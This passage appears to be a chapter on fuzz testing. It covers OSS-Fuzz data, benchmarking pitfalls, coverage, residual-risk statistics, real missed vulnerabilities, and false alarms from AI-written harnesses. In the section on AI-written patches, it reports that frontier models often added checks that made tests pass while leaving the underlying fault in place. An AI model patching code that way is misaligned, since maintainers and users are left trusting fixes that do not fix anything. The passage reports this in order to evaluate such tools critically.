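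Many of these later finds are newly introduced bugs. Zhu and Böhme (2021), cited by Shirai and colleagues, found that recent code changes had caused 77% of the OSS-Fuzz bugs they studied. This supports part of the case for asking for a tool, since even a correct verdict can be out of date by the next release.

### What changes in coverage reveal

A reusable tool also needs upkeep. Shirai and colleagues took the median coverage of all projects at each session and found that it rose steadily, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between coverage and the number of sessions (1 would mean it never fell). Within individual projects, however, the median correlation was only 0.006. The overall rise may have occurred partly because only projects that had been in the service long enough reached the later sessions.

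In mbedtls, an encryption library, the correlation was −0.99. The fuzzers executed about the same number of lines throughout 2,247 measurements while the developers kept adding code, so the share of the code being tested shrank. A developer who saw only that the fuzzers were still running and finding little could easily miss this.

The researchers also compared coverage before and after sessions that found bugs.

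| Coverage during the session | Sessions that found a bug | Sessions that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| Stayed the same | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Fell | 27.9% | 18.4% |

It makes sense that fuzzers find bugs when they reach new code. The link between bugs and falls in coverage is more surprising. Shirai and colleagues think the falls come from large changes to the software, which add untested lines and new bugs at the same time. If so, a change in coverage is often a sign that the program has changed, and the table doesn't prove that raising coverage would by itself expose more bugs. The result also depends on a small part of the records, because the researchers could match only 5,465 of 49,470 reports to a coverage measurement of exactly the same version.

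### Differences between programming languages

Most fuzzing research has focused on C and C++, which leave programmers to manage memory themselves. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues compared six languages in *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026), using 61,444 reports from 559 projects. The last three columns of the table give figures for the median project.

| Language | Projects | Reports | Reproducible reports | Days to detection | Changed code that fuzzers executed |
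|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 78 | 5,364 | about 85% | 7.0 | under 10% |
| C++ | 264 | 47,128 | about 90% | 9.5 | under 10% |
| Go | 74 | 3,180 | about 50% | – | 30.2% |
| Java | 67 | 2,339 | about 85% | 2.8 | under 10% |
| Python | 41 | 769 | about 85% | 26.8 | 22.9% |
| Rust | 35 | 2,664 | 95–99% | 3.9 | under 10% |

More than three quarters of the reports come from C++ projects, so figures for OSS-Fuzz as a whole mostly describe C++. In the median Go project, by contrast, only about half of the crashes were reproducible, so Go developers often can't check a fuzzer's report by rerunning the crash, which is its main advantage over a verdict. The detection times exclude Go because its vulnerability reports lacked the necessary dates.

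Fuzzers executed more of the changed code in Python projects than in C or C++ projects, but took much longer to find the bugs. This complicates the usual assumption that testing new code promptly will catch its bugs promptly. In 79% of Python reports, the fault was in control flow, such as a failed assertion or a function that calls itself too many times. Shirai and colleagues warn that this may reflect what current fuzzers can detect in Python rather than what is usually wrong with Python programs.

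Security labels also vary by language. OSS-Fuzz classed 23% of all reports as vulnerabilities, but 46% of those from Java projects and under 10% of those from Rust projects. Nearly all the Java vulnerabilities were of medium severity, while those in the other languages were mostly critical or high severity. Software assigns the severity levels, so they help in deciding which reports to read first but don't show that anyone managed to attack the program. The projects also differ in size, age and purpose, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the language.

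### What the tracker leaves out

The tracker lists the bugs that fuzzers found, but nobody can tell from it how many they missed. Shirai and colleagues faced this problem when choosing projects for the language study. OSS-Fuzz was fuzzing 1,311 projects by September 2025, and the researchers dropped those with fewer than ten reported bugs, which removed more than half. They reasoned that a project with almost no reported bugs after long fuzzing probably had a faulty setup or harnesses that reached too little code. Some of the dropped projects may simply have been well written, but the tracker can't be used to identify them. OSS-Fuzz has missed serious bugs in projects it had fuzzed for years, as the OpenSSL case showed.

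OSS-Fuzz also misses entire types of vulnerability. Keller and colleagues compared the types of fault it reported with those in the same projects' published vulnerabilities (CVE entries). Even with generous matching, only 9.2% of the reports were of a type that also appeared in the project's CVE entries. Those entries included missing authentication, weak encryption and commands injected through user input, none of which corresponded to a type of crash that OSS-Fuzz reports. A developer assessing whether software is secure needs other checks for these.

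The records also provide little information about AI-written harnesses. A project's own developers normally write its harnesses. The data in the first two studies end before Google began adding AI-written harnesses, and the later two studies don't separate those from human-written ones. The 26 vulnerabilities that Google had credited to AI-written harnesses by late 2024 are a tiny fraction of the total.

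Some of the findings should still hold for AI-written harnesses. ClusterFuzz removes duplicates, shortens inputs and re-tests fixes the same way whoever wrote the harness, so a reproducer should be just as easy to run. The rate of false alarms may not carry over, because it depends on how well the harness is written. The existing records already contain some false alarms. Keller and colleagues found 68 timeouts that went away after a change to OSS-Fuzz's own files, which suggests that the projects' code was not at fault. They also note that developers don't always mark false alarms as such, so a false alarm can be recorded as a fixed bug when an unrelated change makes it disappear.

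### Patches written by AI

Since July 2026, some reports have included a patch from CodeMender, Google DeepMind's repair agent. The patches cover only memory-safety vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, and these projects receive them automatically unless they opt out.

Besides the review by Google's engineers, Kilian and Ingram describe several checks that come before a maintainer sees a patch. Google reads the project's contribution rules and sends nothing if they restrict AI-written code. It then tests the patch in an isolated environment, where the patched software must compile, stop crashing on the reproducer, and still pass its functionality tests. Kilian and Ingram say fuzzing's main advantage over AI scanners is that it produces almost no false alarms. This also helps with patching, because CodeMender starts from a crash that has actually happened.

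The reproducer also serves as an oracle for the repair, though a weaker one than the fuzzer that produced it. In the toy parser, a patch that rejects any picture more than 90 pixels wide would stop the crash that `IMaaa` causes, and might well pass the existing tests. But a picture of 20 by 20 pixels would still cause an overflow, because 400 wraps round to 144. Running the fuzzer again on the patched parser would probably expose the mistake. OSS-Fuzz keeps fuzzing a project after a repair, but the bad patch may already be in use by then.

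Real crashes can mislead in the same way. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a crash whose report showed a read or write outside a block of memory, but the cause was how the program tracked nested elements while reading an XML file. CodeMender found the cause with a debugger and a code search tool, and needed to change only a few lines.

Other AI-written patches have done worse. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, security researchers at the password company 1Password, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complex vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the fault and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Few patches succeeded. The models often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that made the tests pass but left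 the underlying fault in place. The researchers did not test CodeMender, and six difficult cases can't show how often it would fail on ordinary OSS-Fuzz bugs. But their results are a good reason to have someone who knows the code read each patch. Kilian and Ingram describe the review by Google's engineers as temporary, and the maintainers will have to do that work when it ends.

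## How much fuzzers find and what their silence proves

The OSS-Fuzz records can't show how many bugs fuzzers miss, so researchers also run fuzzers under controlled conditions and use statistics to work out what a run without crashes can prove. Both methods matter to the developer who runs an AI-written fuzzer on the image parser overnight and finds no crashes, because the parser may be sound or the fuzzer may be poor.

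### How tests of fuzzers went wrong

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 papers on improving fuzzers and found problems in the experiments of every one. Fuzzing is random, so two runs of the same fuzzer can give different results. Yet 17 of the papers did not report the number of runs, and Klees and colleagues think each of these used only one.

To see whether this mattered, they used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to compare AFL, a widely used engine, with a research version of it called AFLFast. On the video library FFmpeg, AFL's best run produced about 550 crashing inputs and AFLFast's worst produced about 150. A researcher who saw only those two runs would have concluded that AFL was far better. Over 30 runs each, the medians were 382.5 and 369.5, a gap that chance could easily explain.

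The starting inputs and the running time also changed the result. These are median numbers of crashing inputs for nm, a small program that lists the names used in compiled code:

| Starting input | Running time | AFL | AFLFast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 24 hours | 448 | 1,239 |
| One valid file | 24 hours | 23 | 24 |
| Three sampled files | 6 hours | 0 | 4 |
| Three sampled files | 24 hours | 14 | 8 |

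AFLFast is clearly better in the first row and clearly worse in the last, so a paper that reported only one row could mislead readers even if all its numbers were correct.

The number of crashing inputs is also a bad measure of the number of bugs. AFL treats two crashes as different if the inputs executed different sets of branches. By that standard, the fuzzers found 57,142 unique crashes in the program cxxfilt. Klees and colleagues then applied the developers' later patches one at a time, and nine patches fixed all the crashes. Grouping crashes by the chain of calls that led to them worked better, but a bug that AFL counted about 500 times still produced about 46 groups. About 16% of the groups for one bug also contained crashes from another, so keeping only one crash from each group could have discarded the only evidence of a bug.

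Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, read 150 fuzzing papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2023 to check whether researchers had followed the advice in the 2018 paper. They found that 63% of the papers used no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty, such as the spread between runs. Another 15% used the standard Mann–Whitney U test with five runs or fewer, which may be too few to detect anything.

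The test uses only the ranks of the results. With three runs each, there are 20 ways for one fuzzer's results to fall among the six places, all equally likely if the fuzzers are equally good. In two of them, one fuzzer takes all three top places. Even a perfect separation therefore has a 10% chance of happening by luck, so three runs each can never reach the usual 5% threshold. With four runs each, the chance is 2 in 70, or about 3%.

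Many papers also list CVE entries as evidence that their fuzzer is useful in practice. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 of these entries from 35 papers. Developers had fixed or at least acknowledged 43% and ignored 20%. Another 11% were invalid, and the remaining 26% were not yet public. Some of the ignored reports concerned projects abandoned years earlier, so researchers can lengthen their CVE lists by fuzzing unmaintained software.

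Finally, Schloegel and colleagues tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully support the claims they checked. One paper presented MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory. For one program, MemLock found the claimed crashes only after Schloegel's team lowered a memory limit, which the paper had not mentioned. In three other tests, it produced far more "unique" crashes than AFL but found three actual bugs to AFL's four. The team chose papers whose experiments had caught their attention, so the eight are not a random sample. Still, all this is a good reason to distrust a few short runs or a count of crashes as evidence that a new fuzzer, AI-written or not, finds more than an old one.

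### Coverage as a stand-in for bugs

Most of the tests of AI-written harnesses measured coverage, because bugs are too rare to count reliably in a short experiment. A fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs, so low coverage is plainly bad. It is less obvious that a fuzzer with higher coverage will find more bugs.

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested this with 10 fuzzers on 24 programs from OSS-Fuzz. They ran each fuzzer on each program 20 times, for 23 hours per run, which took about 13 years of processor time. The fuzzers produced 341,595 crash reports. Software similar to OSS-Fuzz's grouped these into 409 apparent bugs, which two engineers reduced by hand to 235. If OSS-Fuzz's grouping is about as imperfect, some of the published bug totals count the same fault more than once.

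In tests by Böhme and colleagues, a fuzzer found more bugs as it covered more of a program, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. But when they ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found, the two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.5. Even when two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with more coverage found fewer bugs on some programs, usually 10% to 20% of them.

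These results are compatible because coverage and bug counts both grow while a fuzzer runs. That alone produces a strong correlation, but the correlation doesn't help much in choosing between two fuzzers that have each run for a day. Most of the branches that a fuzzer reached in 23 hours were ones it had reached in the first 15 minutes, while many of the bugs came later, as coverage rose slowly. Finding a bug often takes a particular value or sequence of events in code that the fuzzer has already run many times.

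Later work has made coverage look somewhat better. Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In Bugs We Trust?*, suspected that the bug counts were the unreliable measure. They repeatedly split a set of test programs into two random halves and ranked the fuzzers on each half. The two coverage rankings agreed strongly, while the two bug rankings agreed only weakly on the 2022 data and moderately on Magma, a set of programs in which researchers have reinserted 138 known bugs. On the 2022 data, a coverage ranking from one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than a bug ranking did. On Magma, the two predicted it about equally well.

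So coverage is a reasonable way to compare fuzzers, provided the runs are long enough. Böhme and colleagues found that rankings after 12 hours agreed very strongly with those after 23 hours, but rankings after one hour agreed only moderately. QuartetFuzz's results came from ten-minute runs, which is another reason to be cautious about them. These studies also compared different engines running the same harness, whereas an AI writing a fuzzer usually changes the harness and keeps the engine. Coverage is probably a useful way to compare harnesses too, but these experiments did not test that.

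Comparing fuzzers also doesn't show how many bugs the best one misses. In 7 of the 24 programs, none of the ten fuzzers found a bug. Böhme and colleagues had chosen the programs from versions that OSS-Fuzz's records linked to an unusually high number of bugs, so finding none in these seven is poor evidence that they had none.

### Why each new bug costs more than the last

When a fuzzer finds nothing, an obvious response is to run it for longer or on more machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied this with nearly 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs again. But each additional bug found in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines by a constant factor, so the number needed grows exponentially.

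They explain this with a simple model. Suppose bug *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of being triggered by any one random input. After *n* inputs, the expected number of bugs found is

*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*]

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one of the *n* inputs triggers bug *i*. The fuzzer finds common bugs almost immediately, leaving only rare ones.

For a small example, suppose one machine tries 100 million inputs a day. One input in 100 million triggers the program's most common bug, one in 200 million triggers the next, one in 400 million the one after that, and so on. The formula then gives these results:

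| Machines | Bugs found in a day, on average | Time to repeat one machine's day of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 24 hours |
| 2 | 2.4 | 12 hours |
| 4 | 3.3 | 6 hours |
| 8 | 4.3 | 3 hours |
| 16 | 5.3 | 90 minutes |
| 1,024 | 11.3 | 84 seconds |

Each doubling of the number of machines adds about one bug. Going from 1 machine to 16 adds about four, and so does going from 64 to 1,024. The example assumes there is always a rarer bug to find. If a program had only five bugs, the middle column would level off at five.

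The real data fitted this pattern closely, but Böhme and Falk simulated the thousands of machines by dividing the times recorded in ordinary runs, as if a faster fuzzer had done the same work sooner. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead, so real fuzzing would do somewhat worse.

When a fuzzer has found nothing new for a long time, defenders can take some comfort, because that is decent evidence that nobody will find much by running the same fuzzer a little harder. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing more with 25,000 machines, then uses 2.5 million for a month and finds and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker who then ran the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most five more.

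When a fuzzer stops finding bugs, that is much weaker evidence about what someone with a different harness would find than about what the same harness would find if it kept running. A new harness changes the chance of finding each bug, and can find in minutes a bug that the old one could never reach. That is how Google's AI-written harnesses could find new vulnerabilities in heavily fuzzed projects. If a developer has an AI write a fuzzer and it stops finding bugs after a week, asking for a second harness that works differently will probably achieve more than renting another hundred machines.

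### What a run without crashes proves

There is a standard way to put a number on silence. Let *p* be the share of a fuzzer's inputs that would make the program fail. If the fuzzer picks each input independently, the chance that *n* inputs in a row all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

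(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run of *n* inputs with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/*n* an upper bound with 95% confidence. After five million inputs with no failures, for example, the bound is 3 in 5 million, or about 1 in 1.7 million.

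That would be an excellent result for a program that receives random inputs, but attackers choose their inputs. Suppose the image parser has a fault that occurs only if a 32-bit number in the file has one particular value. There are 2³², or 4,294,967,296, possible values. If a fuzzer fills in that number at random, its chance of hitting the right one in five million tries is

1 − (1 − 1/2³²)^5,000,000 ≈ 5,000,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.12%

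More than 99.8% of such runs would find nothing. The 3/*n* bound would still be correct, since one in 4.3 billion is less than one in 1.7 million. But an attacker who has read the code needs only one file to trigger the fault. For a 95% chance of finding it at random, the fuzzer would need about 13 billion tries, or 149 days at a thousand tries a second.

Real fuzzers sometimes do much better than this. If the program compares the number directly with the dangerous value, some engines can read that value from the comparison and copy it into the next input. This doesn't help when the dangerous value never appears in a comparison, for example when it causes a division by zero.

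### Estimating what the fuzzer has yet to see

The 3/*n* rule uses only the number of clean inputs. A fuzzer also records what the program did with each input, and those records give a rough estimate of how much of the program's behaviour is still unobserved. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who needed to estimate the probability of things they had never observed while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. Ecologists use it to estimate how many species in a forest are still unrecorded. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies it to software, treating a program's behaviours as the species.

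The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next input will produce a new behaviour is

*f*₁ / *n*

where *n* is the number of inputs so far and *f*₁ is the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once. Barakat, in *Towards the absence of bugs*, gives this as the formula for residual risk when fuzzing has found no error.

Behaviours seen only once matter because they indicate how often an input brings something new. If we remove one input from the record and treat it as the next to arrive, its behaviour is new only if no other input produced it, which means that the behaviour appears exactly once in the full record. If this is true of *f*₁ of the *n* inputs, then *f*₁/*n* is a sensible guess for the chance that the actual next input will show a new behaviour.

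Suppose the fuzzer has run five million random inputs through the parser, and they followed 200 different paths through the code. If ten of those paths occurred exactly once, the estimate is that 10 in 5,000,000 inputs, or one in 500,000, will do something new. A first crash would be new behaviour, so the chance that the next input causes one should be no higher than that.

*Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2026) defines residual risk as the probability that the next test input reveals a bug. This is narrower than the chance that any faults remain, and the two can be very different. For the fault that depends on one 32-bit value, suppose the parser handles all other values in the same few ways. After five million inputs, each of these behaviours would almost certainly have occurred many thousands of times. No behaviour would have occurred exactly once, so the estimate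 of residual risk would be zero. That would be nearly right for the next random input, even though the fault remained.

An estimate like this is more useful for deciding when to stop. Lee and Böhme describe ending the run once the estimated chance of discovering anything new falls below a chosen threshold. The developer can then expect little more from this fuzzer, and can try a different harness or read the code instead.

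### Why adaptive fuzzers strain both formulas

Both formulas assume the fuzzer draws each input independently and always in the same way. A coverage-guided fuzzer does neither. It makes most of its inputs by slightly changing saved files, so five million inputs may be variations on a few hundred files and test less than five million independent files would. Using the full number for *n* therefore makes the 3/*n* bound look stronger than it is.

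The chance of finding a particular error also increases as the fuzzer learns, which *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls *adaptive bias*. With the toy parser, the engine became far more likely to produce a file beginning with IM once it had saved `Iaaaa`. Estimates based on the early part of a run therefore understate the chance of later discoveries. Shirai and colleagues report that the 2021 study found existing methods significantly underestimated the remaining risk. Böhme's first experiments in *STADS* had suggested that the estimates held up well for AFL despite this bias, so it is hard to know how far off they will be in a given case.

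Another difficulty pushes the estimate up instead of down. Fuzzers usually record branches, and a single input can execute hundreds of them. If one rare input enters a function for the first time and executes 50 new branches, the formula counts 50 behaviours seen once, although only one unusual thing happened. The formula therefore estimates the average number of new branches the next input will reach. Lee and Böhme point out that this number is always at least as high as the chance of reaching any new code, which they treat as an upper limit on the chance of finding a bug.

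An auditor who gets a residual-risk figure from an AI-written fuzzer should treat it as a rough guide. Researchers have developed estimators that account for adaptive bias, but no estimator can measure the risk in code that the harness cannot reach. The fuzzer will never find a fault there, however long it runs.

### Code that the fuzzer never reached

Known misses on OSS-Fuzz and in other heavily fuzzed software have three main causes, and they call for different responses.

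| Cause | Would a coverage report show the gap? | Would more running time help? |
|---|---|---|
| The fuzzer never reached the code | Usually, if the build includes that code | Rarely |
| It ran the code but never tried the dangerous value | No | Only if the value is not too rare |
| The dangerous input is too large or takes too long | No | No, someone has to change the limits |

GStreamer is the clearest case of code that fuzzers didn't reach. It is the GNOME desktop's standard media library, and Ubuntu uses it to play videos and to make thumbnails when somebody opens a folder. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing it for seven years when a GitHub security researcher reported 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, the project had only two active fuzzers, which covered about 19% of its code. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers,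 and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage. Six of the new vulnerabilities were writes outside a block of memory, like the fault in the toy parser.

Writing more harnesses would have solved only part of the problem. GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets* explains why ordinary fuzzing works badly on MP4 video files. An MP4 file is made of nested boxes, and each box begins with its size. If a fuzzer inserts a few bytes into an inner box, the recorded sizes of that box and every box around it become wrong. Random changes are very unlikely to correct all of these sizes at once. Real videos are also poor starting inputs because they are large.

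The researcher wrote a program that builds small MP4 files from scratch. It creates a random tree of empty boxes, gives each one a valid type, adds a little data, and calculates the sizes last. With about four million of these files, and a similar generator for the MKV format, the researcher found some of the most interesting vulnerabilities, which fuzzing had missed. An AI could also write such a generator when asked for a fuzzer, but a developer would have to know to ask for one, or notice from the coverage that ordinary inputs weren't reaching new code.

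A respectable coverage figure can leave out the dangerous code, as with Poppler, the library Ubuntu's document viewers use to display PDF files. Poppler had 16 fuzzers and about 60% coverage, which GitHub considers above average. But it relies on other libraries for fonts, graphics and images, and their low recorded coverage suggests that OSS-Fuzz built them without coverage markers. If so, the fuzzer would not have kept an input just because it reached new code in one of those libraries.

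The build left out one library entirely, DjVuLibre. Evince, then Ubuntu's default viewer, uses it to open files in DjVu, an old format for scanned documents. The GitHub researcher found a critical vulnerability in the library, and a colleague turned it into an attack that took over a computer when the user opened a malicious file. Studying Poppler's coverage percentage could not have exposed the omission, because the percentage did not include DjVuLibre. An auditor has to compare what the fuzzer built with what users install.

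In Exiv2, the gap was in which functions people thought worth testing. Programs including GIMP and LibreOffice use Exiv2 to read and write the information attached to photographs, such as the date and camera settings. It joined OSS-Fuzz in 2021, and fuzzing found several vulnerabilities, but researchers were still reporting new ones more than three years later. GitHub's explanation is that people who fuzz media formats concentrate on decoding, because an attacker can obviously send someone a malicious file to open. They pay less attention to encoding, although attackers can reach the encoder through websites and other services that convert and rewrite files automatically. An AI that ranks functions by how easily outside data reaches them could favor decoders in the same way.

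Anyone could have found each of these gaps by checking the right list of functions, libraries or fuzzers. GitHub's researcher aims for more than 90% coverage before trying other techniques, a figure based on one person's experience. The researcher says that reaching it requires fuzzing encoders as well as decoders, and deliberately causing failures, such as running out of memory, so that the error-handling code runs. Some developers don't check any of this after their project joins OSS-Fuzz, even when the build fails and nothing is being fuzzed.

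### Values that the fuzzer never tried

Full coverage would not have exposed the next group of bugs. GitHub gives the example of a small web server with a function that divides by 4,312 minus a number the user supplies. If that number is 4,312, the server divides by zero and crashes. The fuzzer ran this function 1,910 times without finding the fault, and a coverage report would mark the line as tested. If the user's number were a random 32-bit number, the chance of hitting 4,312 in 1,910 tries would be less than one in two million.

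FFmpeg, a much more important program, had a fault of this kind for 16 years. It decodes video for a great many services and is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. In the H.264 video format, each frame is divided into slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to, and initially sets every entry to 65,535 to mean that the block doesn't belong to a slice yet. The counter that numbers the slices can go above 65,535, which is the largest value a table entry can hold.

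Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame, so this normally does no harm. But if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is number 65,535, counting from zero. When the decoder handles a block at the edge of the picture, it checks whether the neighbouring block belongs to the same slice. The neighbour doesn't exist, but its entry in the table is also 65,535, so the numbers match and the decoder writes outside its memory. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, trace the mistake to 2003 and say that a change in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Every fuzzer and human reviewer since then had missed it until an AI model found it while examining FFmpeg's code. Carlini and colleagues don't rate it as critical, since an attacker would probably struggle to do more than crash the program.

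Coverage feedback gives a fuzzer little help with this fault. A frame with 60,000 slices executes much the same code as one with six, so the engine is unlikely to save it and add more slices. The fuzzer would have to reach 65,536 slices almost by accident. It would also need a large file, since the frame would take up about 650 kilobytes at ten bytes per slice.

A fault can depend on the order of events, just as it can depend on a value. Fuzzers normally record which steps between pieces of code have occurred, but not the longer sequence they belong to. If a program passes data through several plugins that change shared settings, running the plugins in a different order may cause a fault without producing any step that the fuzzer hasn't already recorded.

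People can help the engine detect some of these differences. One method is to record which function calls led to each step. Another, which GitHub calls *value coverage*, is to divide the possible values of a variable into ranges and add a separate branch for each range. The engine then treats a value in a new range as new code and saves the input. For the web server, this could lead the fuzzer towards 4,312, especially if the ranges near it are narrow. But the number of branches grows quickly, so somebody has to choose a few variables that an outsider controls and that affect dangerous operations. Choosing them takes some understanding of the program, and a developer could reasonably ask an AI to do it and then check the choices.

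### Limits on time and input size

Some faults appear only on inputs that a fuzzer is not allowed to try. Fuzzers depend on speed, often running hundreds or thousands of inputs a second, so they set strict limits on each input. AFL, for example, accepts files of up to one megabyte. In 2022, developers of libxml2, a widely used XML library, dealt with an integer overflow that occurs only if the input is larger than two gigabytes. AFL would never create such a file with its default settings. Raising the limit would allow it to, but each test would take far longer, and the number of possible files grows exponentially with their length.

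Time limits have a similar effect. GitHub says that fuzzers typically allow between 1 and 10 milliseconds per input. Poppler had a fault in a 32-bit counter that tracks how many parts of the program are using a piece of memory. After about 4.3 billion increases, the counter returns to zero and the program releases the memory while it is still in use, which can let an attacker take control. A GitHub researcher wrote a file that triggers the fault, but it took 12 hours to do so.

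Hardly anyone would leave a PDF viewer processing one file for 12 hours, so that fault is not much use to an attacker. But many vulnerabilities take only a few seconds to trigger, and a victim might well wait that long. A few seconds is still hundreds of times longer than a fuzzer usually allows for each input. GitHub's researchers know of no effective way to fuzz for such faults. They look for them with tools that analyse the code without running it, with tools that work out mathematically which inputs reach which parts of the code, or by reading the code themselves.

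## When the AI-written tool is itself wrong

A fuzzer can miss faults even when it works as intended, and its harness, like any program, can also contain mistakes. A faulty harness can produce false reports of faults, or run for years without testing the code it was meant to test. Both problems occur in harnesses written by people as well as by AI.

### Real crashes that are not the library's fault

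Suppose the toy image library also has an encoder, which turns pixels into a file. An AI writes this harness for it (the usual headers are left out):

```c
// From the library's manual: pixels must hold width * height bytes
// for a grey picture, and three times as many for a colour picture.
void encode_image(const uint8_t *pixels, int width, int height, int colour);

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
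    if (size < 3) return 0;
    int width = data[0] + 1, height = data[1] + 1;
    int colour = data[2] & 1;                      // 1 if the byte is odd
    uint8_t *pixels = calloc(width * height, 1);   // enough only for grey
    encode_image(pixels, width, height, colour);
    free(pixels);
    return 0;
}
```

The harness lets the fuzzer choose between grey and colour, but always sets aside one byte per pixel. If the third byte is odd and the picture is 10 by 10 pixels, the encoder tries to read 300 bytes from a 100-byte block. AddressSanitizer stops it and reports that `encode_image` read past the end of the block.

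The report is accurate, and anyone can reproduce the crash. But the fault is in the harness, not the library, because the harness broke a rule in the manual. Here the reproducer includes the harness as well as a file, so the developer also has to know whether the harness used the library correctly.

Lyu and colleagues describe a real case of this kind in libaom, a video library that Chromium uses. An AI-written harness let the fuzzer choose between two image formats but set aside memory for only one of them. The crash happened several calls deep inside the library, so it looked like an arithmetic error in libaom. PromeFuzz, the AI system being tested, had a language model judge the crash from the chain of calls and a summary of the encoding function's rules. The summary was accurate, but the harness had broken a rule in another file, and the model wrongly blamed the library.

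### How common false alarms are

Yang and colleagues used their system, HarnessAgent, to write 1,854 harnesses for functions in 11 libraries. They ran each one for an hour and found 15 real bugs and 43 false alarms. All nine crashes in libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, were false alarms. Some harnesses called a function before the library was ready for it, some released memory that the library was still using, and others passed invalid arguments. HarnessAgent also targets internal functions, which outside programs don't normally call, and this probably made such mistakes more likely.

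Lyu and colleagues compared their own system, FuzzAgent, with the earlier systems PromptFuzz, PromeFuzz and ProteusFuzz, which extends PromeFuzz. All four used the same language model on up to 20 libraries. Each system generated harnesses five times per library, and the researchers fuzzed each set five times for 24 hours. They then checked by hand every crash that remained classified as a library bug after the system's own filtering.

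| System | What people checked | Number | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessAgent | Crashes from one-hour runs | 58 | 43 (74%) |
| PromptFuzz | Crashes left after filtering | 89 | 84 (94.38%) |
| PromeFuzz | Crashes left after filtering | 316 | 315 (99.68%) |
| ProteusFuzz | Crashes left after filtering | 439 | 435 (99.09%) |
| FuzzAgent | Crashes left after filtering | 128 | 26 (20.31%) |

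The PromptFuzz and PromeFuzz teams had reported much lower rates, 13.6% and 10.3%, according to figures Sheng and colleagues collected. Those rates came from 44 and 29 crashes in different experiments. Lyu's team had an interest in making FuzzAgent look good, and it judged the crashes itself. But Lyu also led the work on PromptFuzz, so the poor result for that system is not just criticism of a rival. The exact percentages may not hold for other libraries and models, but the comparison is good evidence that the older filters often fail in long runs.

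PromptFuzz's filter runs each harness briefly and discards it if it crashes. This removes harnesses that fail on almost any input, but not those that fail only on unusual input. PromeFuzz's filter relies on a language model's judgement, and Lyu and colleagues worked out why the model was wrong in 315 cases. In 239, the answer depended on values that existed only while the program was running, such as the chosen image format. In another 55, the model didn't have the relevant rule. In the remaining 21, it had enough evidence but misread it.

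FuzzAgent therefore re-runs each crash in a debugger, a program that can pause another program and show the values it is using. The AI looks up the library's rules for those values and checks whether the harness broke any of them. In the libaom case, the debugger shows which format the fuzzer chose and how much memory the harness set aside.

The researchers caught 20 of FuzzAgent's 26 remaining false alarms when they tried to reproduce the crashes themselves, and dropped the other six after hearing from maintainers. Only one of the six was a mistake in the harness. Three concerned behaviour that the maintainers considered normal but had not documented. For example, the video library libvpx ran out of memory on an enormous picture, but its format allows pictures of up to 65,536 by 65,536 pixels. The maintainers treated the last two as weaknesses they did not plan to fix in the current release.

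A stronger model, GLM-5.2, recognised 14 of the 20 false alarms that the researchers had caught. They tested it only on cases where the harness was at fault, so the test can't show whether the model would also dismiss real bugs.

### Clean runs that test almost nothing

A false alarm at least gives somebody a reason to look at the harness. A harness that misses its target gives no such warning. FuzzingBrain, the team behind QuartetFuzz, found an example in libyaml, a library that reads and writes YAML, a text format often used for settings files. The harness was supposed to read a file, write it out again, read the result, and check that the two versions matched. This is a simplified version of the first part:

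```c
while (yaml_parser_parse(&parser, &event)) {
    if (copy_event(&saved[n++], &event))   // returns 1 on success
        goto cleanup;                      // so every success ends the test
    yaml_emitter_emit(&emitter, &event);   // the code under test
}
```

`copy_event` returns 1 when it succeeds, but the harness treated 1 as a failure, so it stopped after copying the first piece of any valid file. It never tested the code that writes YAML or compared the two versions. But it compiled, it didn't crash, and its coverage still rose because the reading code ran. It stayed on OSS-Fuzz for years. Adding one exclamation mark reversed the condition, and the fuzzer then reached 2,479 steps between pieces of code, up from 166.

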